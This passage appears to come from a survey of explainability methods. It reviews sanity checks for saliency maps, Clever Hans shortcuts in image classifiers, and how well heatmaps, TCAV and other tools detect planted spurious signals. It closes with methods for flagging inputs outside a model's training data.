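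Most of them are internal methods that use gradients. They score every pixel by how much it contributes to the predicted class, and researchers display the scores as a heatmap, also called a saliency map.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this requirement into two tests. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. In the label test, they trained some networks on the true labels and others on shuffled ones. The networks trained on shuffled labels were more than 95% accurate on the training images but no better than guessing on new ones, so they had memorized the labels without learning anything general about which images go with which labels.

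The simplest method tested is the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. Guided Backprop also works backwards from the output to the pixels, but it sets negative values to zero at each step, which gives cleaner pictures. GradCAM stops at the last convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filters all over the image) and produces a coarse map of the regions that supported the class. Guided GradCAM multiplies a GradCAM map by a Guided Backprop map.

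The gradient and GradCAM passed. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed the weight test because their heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Backprop's heatmaps did change on the network with shuffled labels, but they still gave positive scores to most of the handwritten digit, so a viewer could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

A heatmap from a network with random weights can outline a bird because of how convolutional layers work. Adebayo's team analysed a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which filter positions around it are active. The pattern of active positions is the same across a uniform patch of sky, so the gradient is too. The pattern changes at an edge, and the heatmap shows a line there. An edge detector, an old image-processing tool that uses no model, produces very similar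 pictures.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. It scores the pixels of an image $x$ as

$$(x-\bar x)\times\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big)}{\partial x}\,d\alpha,$$

where $S$ is the class score and $\bar x$ is a baseline, usually a black image. In words, it averages the gradient over a series of images that fade in from black, then multiplies the average by each pixel's brightness. A black pixel therefore scores zero whatever the weights are, and the heatmap of a white digit on a black background will look like the digit for almost any network. When Adebayo and his co-authors randomized the top layers, the signs of the scores became scrambled and the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero. When they ignored the signs, the correlation stayed high, and the bird was still visible after they had randomized several blocks of layers. As two of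 the method's inventors have pointed out in its defence, it passes if one keeps the signs.

### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight. A trained network's heatmap should highlight it, but the heatmap of an untrained network that responds to any bright stroke will too. Similar heatmaps are therefore not evidence against the method. Photographs with one centred object have much the same problem.

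They therefore built tasks in which the right heatmap must differ from that of a network that has learned nothing about the labels. For one task, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, at random positions. The label was always the class of the photograph that belonged to a fixed group of five classes, which included espresso. For a network trained on these pairs, Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso, while for an untrained one it highlighted both photographs. In another task, they added rectangles and circles to pictures of digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backprop highlighted the object that each network was trained to name.

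Guided Backprop depends on what a model has learned, at least in some tasks. But that doesn't help someone looking at a photograph with a single bird in the middle, because Guided Backprop would outline the bird whether or not the model had been trained. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that even a careful version of the test is too weak to choose between methods, since the plain gradient and Guided Backprop both pass theirs.

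Another objection concerns how one measures the change in a heatmap. Adebayo's team used several measures, including the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. For each pair of patches, it multiplies a factor that compares their average values by a factor that compares their patterns. For patches $a$ and $b$, the second factor is

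$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(a,b)+c}{\mathrm{var}(a)+\mathrm{var}(b)+c},$$

where cov is the covariance, var the variance and $c$ a small constant. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that random noise does extremely well on a test that rewards low similarity. Two independent noise maps have a covariance of about zero. If their variances are 0.04 and $c$ is 0.0009, the second factor is 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so part of the plain gradient's good result may come from noise rather than from sensitivity to the model.

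Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct heatmap should not change completely when someone randomizes some of a network's layers. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so the lake should stay blank even when the upper layers are random. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry activations past a layer unchanged. Randomizing a layer in that network left the outputs closely correlated with the originals, and an accurate explanation should reflect that.

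For comparison, the team blurred the highest-scoring regions of each image and recorded how fast the model's confidence fell. Guided Backprop and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) both beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients by a wide margin. LRP divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn, from the output back to the pixels. Several members of the team helped invent LRP, which ranks poorly in the randomization tests, so they had a stake in the outcome. But the point about noise follows from the formula. The team accepts the weight test as a pass-or-fail check and rejects it only as a way to rank methods that pass.

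Researchers still use the test to support stronger claims than that. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the heatmaps of an image classifier called HiT and takes the low similarity after randomization as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, although pure noise would also have given low similarity.

### A tag on pictures of horses

A heatmap that depends on the model may still not lead anyone to a shortcut. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports a case in which one did. The researchers used LRP to compare two classifiers of everyday photographs, a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier. The latter is an older design that summarizes small patterns in an image and feeds the summary to a linear model. The two had almost the same average precision on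 horses (81.6% and 80.5%), so the test scores gave no reason to suspect a shortcut.

The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where the photograph had a small source tag. The researchers checked the data and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The collection, PASCAL VOC, had been a standard benchmark for years, but apparently nobody had noticed the tags.

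They then confirmed the suspicion by editing pictures. When they erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". The training data lacked counterexamples like this, with the tag but no horse.

Such a model is often called a Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. The horse was actually relying on its questioners' facial expressions (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

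A heatmap can expose a flaw in the data only if the model relies on that flaw, so someone who had explained only the neural network would not have found the tag. Lapuschkin's team thinks the network behaved differently partly because it had already learned from ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection with several kinds of horse-like animal. The network had also trained on a later edition of PASCAL VOC, so the comparison isn't exact.

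### Markings on chest X-rays

A drop in accuracy was the first warning that models detecting COVID-19 from X-rays had learned shortcuts. Several published systems were trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly in the training data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system using 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

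The team considered other reasons for the drop, but simpler models did no better, and counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease in it did not help either. Heatmaps, which suggested what the models were using, sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the two sources.

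DeGrave's team also trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and vice versa. The networks changed the lungs but often added or removed markers too. Because the networks learned from the X-rays and not from the classifier, these changes reflect the data. To connect the changes to the classifier, the team ran it on the altered images, and it reliably assigned them to the new class.

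To confirm that the markers affected the prediction, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. A marker of the style more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other style lowered them. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size, which had significantly less effect. The control matters because any edit makes an image less like the training data, which alone might change the output. Moving the collarbones up to the top border, as they might appear if the patient were positioned differently, also raised the predicted odds.

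Testing at a new hospital would not catch every such shortcut. Similar networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam almost as well in the outside data. If either is related to the disease in both places, a model can use it as a shortcut and still do well on the outside test.

In both investigations, the conclusive evidence came from querying the model again with an edited image. Researchers used the heatmap to decide what to edit. They could do so because the images they were viewing contained the tag or marker, and because a person recognized that it had nothing to do with horses or lungs.

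### A planted shortcut

Successes like these don't show how often heatmaps miss a shortcut, because shortcuts that nobody finds go unreported. To measure this, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts themselves (*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They used three tasks: judging bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognizing ten breeds of dog. In each task, they added a signal to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the bone-age task, for example, every training image in the pre-puberty class got a tag reading "MGH".

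They checked that the models had picked up the shortcut by computing a spurious score. For a signal $c$ planted in class $j$, it is

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j} = \Pr\big[f(x^{+c}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big],$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted class and $x^{+c}$ is the image with the signal added. If adding the tag to 100 hands that the model had assigned to other ages makes it assign 90 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. The team called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. The words "faulty" and "sound" are used for these models below.

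The study then compared heatmaps by SSIM in three ways:

- The known-signal measure compares the faulty model's heatmap of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. High values are good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the faulty and sound models' heatmaps of an ordinary, untagged image. If they are very similar, someone who has only ordinary images is unlikely to notice a problem.
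- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' heatmaps of a tagged image. If they are very similar, the sound model will look as if it relied on the tag. A variant compares the sound model's heatmap directly with the ideal map of the tag.

As a rule of thumb, the paper treats similarity values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. SmoothGrad, the one new method, averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image.

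| Task | Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | Sound model against ideal map of tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Bone age | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Bone age | Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Bone age | Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knee | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
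| Knee | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Knee | Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Knee | Guided Backprop | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Dog breeds | Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Dog breeds | Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

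All four methods highlighted the tag when the faulty model relied on it, and Guided Backprop did this best. But they also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not rely on it. With the plain gradient on dogs, the sound model's heatmap was closer to the ideal map of the tag (similarity 0.76) than the faulty model's was (0.71). The earlier analysis of convolutional layers suggests one reason, which is that a heatmap might pick out the tag's sharp edges regardless of training. Part of the similarity may also come from areas away from the tag that are blank in both maps. Whatever the cause, a bright tag in a heatmap doesn't establish that the model relies on the tag, but it is a reason to erase the tag and run the model again.

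The blurred background was much harder to detect, with known-signal values of only 0.13 to 0.35 even when the researchers knew about it. A heatmap shows where the model is sensitive, but someone who sees a highlighted background still has to guess that the model is responding to its sharpness rather than to what it depicts.

The study also tested TCAV, a concept-based method. The user collects images that show a concept, such as a hospital tag, and trains a linear classifier to distinguish the model's activations on those images from its activations on other images. The classifier's weights give a direction in activation space, and TCAV measures how much the score for a class rises when the activations move in that direction. Unlike a probe alone, TCAV tests whether the model's output responds to the concept.

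When the researchers supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV showed that the faulty model relied on them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. It failed on the blur. When the researchers supplied only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, a statistical test found no difference between the scores of faulty and sound models, so someone who didn't think of the tag would have had no warning.

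Finally, the team applied influence functions to a simpler stand-in for each network to rank the training images that mattered most for a prediction. For an image with a planted signal, more of the top-ranked training images had the same signal when the model was faulty. This helps only someone who already knows to start from such an image. A common check on these rankings can also mislead. It measures how many of the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the image in question, and the faulty models scored better on it, probably because the planted signal occurs in only one class, so images that share it also share a label.

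### Different heatmaps, no pointer to the tag

The cause-for-concern column doesn't fit easily with the paper's conclusion that these methods fail to reveal unknown shortcuts. For every method except Guided Backprop, the similarity between faulty and sound models' heatmaps on ordinary images is only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by the paper's rule of thumb. If the heatmaps differ that much, it seems someone should notice.

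To notice the difference, an engineer would need a sound model for comparison, and an engineer who has just received one model doesn't have that. The difference also wouldn't reveal its cause, because the tag isn't in these images and so no heatmap of them can highlight it. At most, the engineer would see a hand with an unusual pattern of bright spots.

It isn't clear that the shortcut causes the difference. The team trained five models of each kind from different random seeds, but the reported results don't include the similarity between two *sound* models. Models that fit the same data equally well can work differently, and noisy heatmaps have a low SSIM whatever they depict, so two sound models might also score around 0.4. The low values look even less informative given the results for the blur. For the same three methods, the similarity between faulty and sound models was 0.22 to 0.38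 for the blur, lower than for the tag in all nine comparisons, although the blur was harder to detect.

The measure is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes the engineer has only untagged images. Test images usually come from the same records as the training images, as they did for the horses, so some would contain the tag. But the engineer would still have to pick out the tag from everything else the heatmaps highlight.

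### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some, chosen at random, received an explicit warning about possible spurious signals. Participants saw explanations from SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions, or only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

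| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group reliably rejected the faulty model. SmoothGrad and TCAV helped somewhat, since people who saw either one rated the faulty model 3 and the sound one 4, while people who saw only predictions rated both 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and that rating would probably not stop a hospital from buying the model. People who saw influence functions rated both models 3, so their doubts were unrelated to the fault.

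Among people who were warned, only those who saw TCAV rated the faulty model below the middle of the scale. The warning may have helped them most because each TCAV score is labeled with a concept. Someone who suspects that the model relies on a tag can look up the score for "tag", but they would have to interpret a heatmap.

This and the measurements support the view that these methods are better at confirming a suspected shortcut than at discovering an unknown one. To confirm one with a heatmap, the paper recommends using images that contain the suspected signal and explaining the score of the class associated with that signal. An engineer can do this only after someone has named a signal and a class.

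### Searching a whole dataset

The best evidence against this view comes from methods that compare thousands of explanations at once. Lapuschkin's team built one called SpRAy, which computes a heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, links each one to its nearest neighbours, and searches for groups only loosely connected to the rest. A person then inspects one group at a time instead of every heatmap.

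SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures into four groups. In one, the heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and in another, hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two, they highlighted the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The researchers already knew about the source tag, but SpRAy also found a new shortcut in the neural network. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had filled out the others by repeating the pixels at the border. In pictures of aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. They confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

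Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, did something similar with text. They scored each word of a text by its gradient, kept the five highest-scoring words, and grouped texts with similar scores. To check the method, they altered a set of film reviews so that certain pairs of made-up words determined the label. One group then contained all 227 test examples with such a pair and no others.

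On real film reviews the result was less complete. Among 2,500 reviews that the model had judged negative, 245 contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", which reveals the label. Ratings appeared in 98% of the reviews in one group, but that group contained only half of the 245. The method missed most of the others because the gradient had given their digits little weight. Grouping the texts by the model's final activations had worked perfectly for the planted rule, but it failed here. Other researchers had already found the ratings by reading reviews, so this too was a rediscovery. Still, this group would have stood out to someone who didn't know about the problem, because its top terms were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2".

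So researchers can discover a shortcut when it is common enough to form a group and the underlying heatmaps can locate it. The tag and the padding met both conditions. The blur probably would not, because the heatmaps did poorly on it even when the researchers knew where to look. ACE, which automatically finds concepts for TCAV, had a similar weakness. It cuts images into segments and treats recurring segments as concepts. When Adebayo's team tried the segmentation step on their planted signals, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

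Some medical researchers look for shortcuts in the data instead. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes AutoQC, a tool that computes statistics for a large collection of X-rays and suggests which images a person should review before anyone trains a model on the collection. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. For example, if the detector for image sharpness separates positive from negative X-rays better than chance, sharpness predicts the label in that collection. The paper reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. These detectors can find a shortcut that no existing model uses. But like TCAV, they test only for signals that someone has thought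 of, and a positive result doesn't show that a particular model relies on the signal.

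## Can an explanation warn that an input lies outside the training data?

Suppose a 79-year-old woman applies for a loan, and the oldest borrower in the bank's records was 60. The model returns a risk score for her, and SHAP splits that score among her features just as it would for a typical applicant. Before reading the explanation, a loan officer would want to know whether the records contain anyone like her.

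### Counting similar examples

The most direct check is the coverage test of Asudeh and colleagues, which needs neither an explanation nor a model. An applicant passes if at least $k$ past borrowers lie within a distance $\rho$ of her. The uncovered region is the set of all points that fail. With two attributes, one can draw this region by putting a circle of radius $\rho$ around each past borrower. Every point inside fewer than $k$ circles is uncovered. If $k$ is 2, even the position of a past borrower is uncovered when no other borrower lies within $\rho$ of her, because it is inside only her own circle.

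Checking an applicant against every past borrower takes time and requires access to the records. The team computes the uncovered region in advance, so the bank can quickly check whether an applicant falls inside it and, if so, attach a warning. For two attributes and $n$ borrowers, this lookup takes time proportional to $k + \log n$. With many attributes, computing the exact region is impractical, so the team approximates it by random sampling.

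More attributes also make the test harder to pass. Suppose a million borrowers are spread evenly over the possible values, and $\rho$ is a tenth of each attribute's range. With two attributes, the circle around an applicant takes up about 3% of the space and contains some 31,000 borrowers. With ten attributes, the ball takes up about $2.6 \times 10^{-10}$ of the space, so almost nobody has even one neighbour. Real borrowers cluster, which makes neighbours more likely, but someone still has to pick the few attributes that matter or accept a much larger $\rho$.

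The distance between two images' pixel values is a poor guide to how alike the images look. If a black-and-white striped shirt moves sideways by the width of one stripe, nearly every pixel on it switches color, but a person sees the same shirt. Text has to pass through a network that turns it into a list of numbers before anyone can measure a distance, so two texts count as close if that network represents them similarly. Nobody can judge whether 0.1 is a small distance between two such lists the way a loan officer can judge whether two incomes are close. For images and text, it would be convenient if the explanation itself contained the warning.

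### An input of 50

An ordinary feature attribution does not show whether an input lies outside the training data. Shapley values, for example, always add up to the model's output for that input minus its average output, whether or not the training data included similar inputs.

Suppose the model $f(x) = 2x$ was trained on inputs between −1 and 1 with a mean of 0. The input 0.5 gets a score of 1. The input 50 gets a score of 100, which looks like overwhelming evidence, although no training input was above 1. If the training inputs had run from −100 to 100, with the same mean, and had produced the same model, the score would still be 100, because the training inputs affect the score only through their mean.

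Someone who had kept the training inputs' scores, which all lie between −2 and 2, would notice that 100 is far outside that range. But the score is extreme only because this model's output keeps rising. A decision tree gives the same output for every input beyond its last split. If that split is at 0.9, inputs of 0.95 and 50 get the same unremarkable score. So how unusual an explanation looks depends on how the model extrapolates, which the training examples don't determine.

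### Heatmaps of unfamiliar images

*An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) says earlier work found that attributions cannot be used to detect unfamiliar images, because the attributions resemble those of a model trained on such images. The work it cites, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), makes a more cautious claim. It computed heatmaps for the same small grey pictures of clothes from several networks, one trained on clothes and the others on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet.

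The plain-gradient heatmaps from the clothes network and the digit network looked somewhat alike, with a structural similarity of 0.70, which is moderate by the rule of thumb used for planted shortcuts. But their pixel rankings were unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.001. Guided Backprop's heatmaps agreed more on both measures, with a structural similarity of 0.81 and a rank correlation of 0.51.

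Adebayo and colleagues conclude that judging such heatmaps by eye may be misleading. An engineer who has only the digit network can't test for a low rank correlation instead, because computing the correlation requires a second network trained on clothes.

The team also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for dog breed classifiers. In one condition, the dogs were breeds that the model had never trained on. The testers did not recommend the model, mainly because they could see that its labels were wrong rather than because of the heatmaps. The team notes that this might not carry over to tasks where people lack expertise. A loan officer, for example, can't see that a risk score is wrong.

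Another possible signal is how faithful the explanation is to the model. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that faithfulness scores rose in many cases on unfamiliar text, though they had expected them to fall. They trained classifiers on one collection of reviews and tested them on others. They measured how well the model's confidence held up when they kept only the words an attribution method ranked highest (sufficiency), and how far it fell when they removed those words (comprehensiveness).

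Faithfulness scores are not much use as a warning that an input is unfamiliar, because they can rise or fall on such inputs. When a model trained on Yelp reviews was tested on sentences from film reviews, the best method's sufficiency rose from 0.32 to 0.45. But the sufficiency of randomly chosen words also rose, from 0.23 to 0.41, so the method's advantage over random choice shrank from 0.09 to 0.04. The two researchers call the raw increase misleading and recommend always reporting the random baseline. In the wildlife study described earlier, a faithfulness score fell on photographs from new locations.

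### The size of a verified explanation

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had more success with a different kind of explanation. Their system, VeriX+, looks for a set of pixels that is enough to guarantee the model's decision. If $A$ is that set and $B$ contains all the other pixels, then for every altered image $x'$,

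$$x'_A = x_A \ \text{ and } \ \|x'_B - x_B\| \le \epsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x') = f(x).$$

As long as the pixels in $A$ stay fixed, no change of up to $\epsilon$ in the others can alter the predicted class. VeriX+ proves this with a solver that uses the network's weights, so it is an internal method. Sampling altered images cannot prove it, because there are infinitely many.

VeriX+ starts with all the pixels, sorted from least to most sensitive, and uses a solver to check whether half of them can vary without changing the class. If they can, it leaves them out of the explanation. If not, it splits that half and repeats the check on smaller batches, down to single pixels. The remaining pixels form the explanation. It is minimal in the sense that no pixel can be dropped from it, though a different set of pixels might be smaller.

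Wu and colleagues tested the number of pixels in an explanation as a warning signal, using a network trained on handwritten digits. They gave the network 300 digits, 300 everyday photographs from CIFAR-10 and 300 pictures of traffic signs, all in grey and at the same size. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the signal ranks a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random digit. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The pixel count scored 93% for the photographs and 98% for the traffic signs, better in both cases than the network's confidence.

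This was an easy test, since a photograph of a lorry looks very different from a handwritten digit. The network had only two small convolutional layers, yet computing an explanation still took 42 seconds on average. Large explanations are also not specific to unfamiliar images, and may just mean that a digit was badly written. In another digit network, the average explanation had 177 pixels for correctly classified digits and 399 for misclassified ones.

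A more basic problem is that explanation size measures how easily small changes to an input can alter the decision, not how far the input lies from the training data. Suppose the model $2x$ becomes a classifier that answers "yes" whenever its output is positive, and $\epsilon$ is 0.05. For the input 0.01, a small change flips the answer, so the explanation must include $x$. For the input 50, no permitted change flips the answer, so the explanation is empty and 50 looks like the safer input. The method worked on the photographs because small changes could easily alter the digit network's decisions about them. Another network's decisions about equally unfamiliar images might be harder to alter.

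### Comparing batches of explanations

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, return to the idea of keeping the old scores for comparison, but apply it to whole batches of inputs. For the bank's model, their detector would work as follows:

1. Compute Shapley values for past applicants whom the bank held out of training, and label these explanations 0.
2. Compute Shapley values for this month's applicants, and label them 1.
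3. Train a second classifier to tell from an explanation which group it came from.
4. Test that classifier on explanations it has not seen. An AUC near 0.5 means that it can't tell the groups apart.

If the classifier succeeds, its weights show which features' scores have changed. The bank doesn't need to know whether the new applicants repaid.

Explanations can reveal changes in the data that outputs do not. Suppose the model is $x_1 + x_2$. In the training data, $x_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2, and in the new data they swap ranges. The outputs have the same distribution as before, so monitoring only the outputs would miss the change. But the explanation's score for $x_1$, which is $x_1 - 0.5$, ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 in the training data and now ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. With a fixed baseline, the outputs cannot change while all the scores stay the same, because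 the scores add up to the output minus a constant.

Mougan and colleagues compared their detector with several others in two experiments. In the first, they generated artificial data in which two features keep their individual distributions but become increasingly correlated. In the second, they trained a model to predict income using only White people from a US dataset, then tested it on batches with a growing share of people from a group it had not seen. Race was not an input to the model. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the true size of the change, so 1 is ideal. The income column is for a model built from many decision trees.

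| Measure | New correlation between features | Unseen group in income data |
|---|---|---|
| Test on each input column | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Classifier on outputs | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Distance between output distributions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Explanation shift | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Explanation shift did well in both experiments, but its lead was small. For the unseen group, comparing the input columns one by one worked just as well. On the made-up data, watching the outputs was almost as good. The classifier on inputs was a logistic regression, which can't detect a new correlation between two features if neither one's average changes. A more flexible classifier might have done better.

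The stronger argument for the method is that it indicates which features are involved. The team trained an income model on people in California in 2014 and applied the detector to data from 2018. California had changed least. Puerto Rico differed most from the training data, mainly because of the scores for place of birth.

The detector works on batches of inputs and is much weaker on individuals. Across different models on the income data, its AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.63. Over thousands of people, that can be enough to show that a group differs, but it would be a poor basis for warning a loan officer about one applicant. The detector also can't identify a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. If a recession makes the same kinds of people default more often, the inputs, outputs and explanations all stay the same until someone records the defaults.

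Mougan and colleagues consider it an advantage that the detector ignores changes in features the model doesn't use, since those changes can't affect the model's outputs. For coverage gaps, this can be a serious drawback. Suppose the bank's records have a column for debts to instalment apps, but the entry is zero for every past borrower. A decision tree can't learn to use a column that never varies. When applicants with large app debts arrive, the column still gets a score of zero, and the detector finds no change. Comparing the column's values for past borrowers and new applicants would reveal the change immediately.

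### Explaining the model's uncertainty

The methods so far explain a prediction and then look for something odd in the explanation. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, explain the model's uncertainty instead. This requires a model that estimates its uncertainty, and they mainly use Bayesian neural networks. Such a network doesn't settle on one set of weights $w$. It averages the predictions of many sets, each counted according to how plausible it is given the training data $\mathcal{D}$:

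$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

In practice the integral is too hard to compute exactly, so the team approximates it with a sample of weights.

In the example of two features that always agree, the three functions fit the training data equally well but output 1, 0 and 2 for the unseen input (1,0). Such disagreement, called epistemic uncertainty, can reveal a gap in the training data. It tends to grow as inputs get further from the training examples.

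Aleatoric uncertainty, by contrast, comes from noise in the data. If every plausible model gives an applicant a 50% chance of default, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half of the models give her 0% and half give 100%, the average is also 50%, but the spread in predictions points to a coverage gap, which more training examples like her could fill.

CLUE looks for the smallest plausible change that would make the model certain. It uses a generative network that has learned to compress each input into a short list of numbers $z$ and to rebuild a realistic input $\mu(z)$ from that list. Starting from the compressed version of the uncertain input $x_0$, CLUE adjusts $z$ step by step, for at most 35 steps, to minimize

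$$\mathcal{H}\big(y \mid \mu(z)\big) + d\big(\mu(z),\, x_0\big),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the model's uncertainty and $d$ is the distance from the original input. Searching through $z$ keeps the result realistic. When the team simply followed the gradient of uncertainty in the pixels of a handwritten digit, they got a picture that looked like noise but made the network certain.

Suppose the bank's model is uncertain about a 22-year-old with a large mortgage, and CLUE returns a 35-year-old who is otherwise the same. This suggests the bank's records contain few young borrowers with mortgages. Antorán and colleagues propose using CLUE this way to find groups for which a lender should collect more data. But the model could also be uncertain because young people's repayments really are harder to predict, so the bank would have to count the young borrowers in its records to confirm the gap.

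In a user study, machine learning students saw one person about whom the model was uncertain and one about whom it was certain, then predicted whether it would be certain about a third. Ten students took each version of the 18-question survey. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE had produced the certain example, 62% when other people had chosen it or it was random, and 53% when it came from a single step along the gradient. This is good evidence that CLUE helps people predict when a model will be uncertain, but the students didn't have to work out what the training data lacked.

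A further test used artificial data so that the team could check whether a change that made the model more certain also made it more accurate. They scored each method on how much error it removed relative to the size of the change. For epistemic uncertainty, CLUE scored best on two of the five datasets. A rival method that replaces selected features with their expected values scored best on two others, and the two methods tied on the fifth.

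CLUE depends heavily on its generative network. When that network was too simple, just passing a digit through it lowered the model's uncertainty considerably, before any search. The explanation then highlighted strokes that the generative network couldn't reproduce, whether or not they had caused the uncertainty. A more powerful generative network reduced the problem, and it can be trained on extra unlabeled data.

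There may also be several changes that would make the model certain, but CLUE normally returns only one. *δ-CLUE* (2021) returns a varied set of changes within a chosen distance in the compressed space. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a version that summarizes the changes, so an auditor does not have to inspect each one.

None of these methods helps when the model is confident and wrong. Antorán and colleagues generated explanations only for the roughly 20% of test inputs with the highest uncertainty. If the bank's records have no column for app debts, every plausible model ignores those debts, so they cause no uncertainty to explain.

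### Groups with many errors

Comparing predictions with the right answers does reveal confident mistakes. Slice discovery methods look for groups of similar inputs, called slices, on which a model makes unusually many errors. For example, models that detect collapsed lungs on X-rays have learned to rely on the chest drains that doctors insert as treatment, so they often miss collapsed lungs in patients who don't have a drain yet. These patients form a slice, but hospital records may not list who had a drain, in which case nobody can look up the slice's error rate.

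*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) finds such groups in three steps. It first converts each input into a list of numbers, using a network that places inputs and written descriptions in the same space, so that a picture of a bird lies near the word "bird". It then groups inputs that are close together and have similar labels and similar predictions. For example, pictures of empty sky that the model has mistaken for birds would form one group. Finally, it uses the shared space to find a description for each group.

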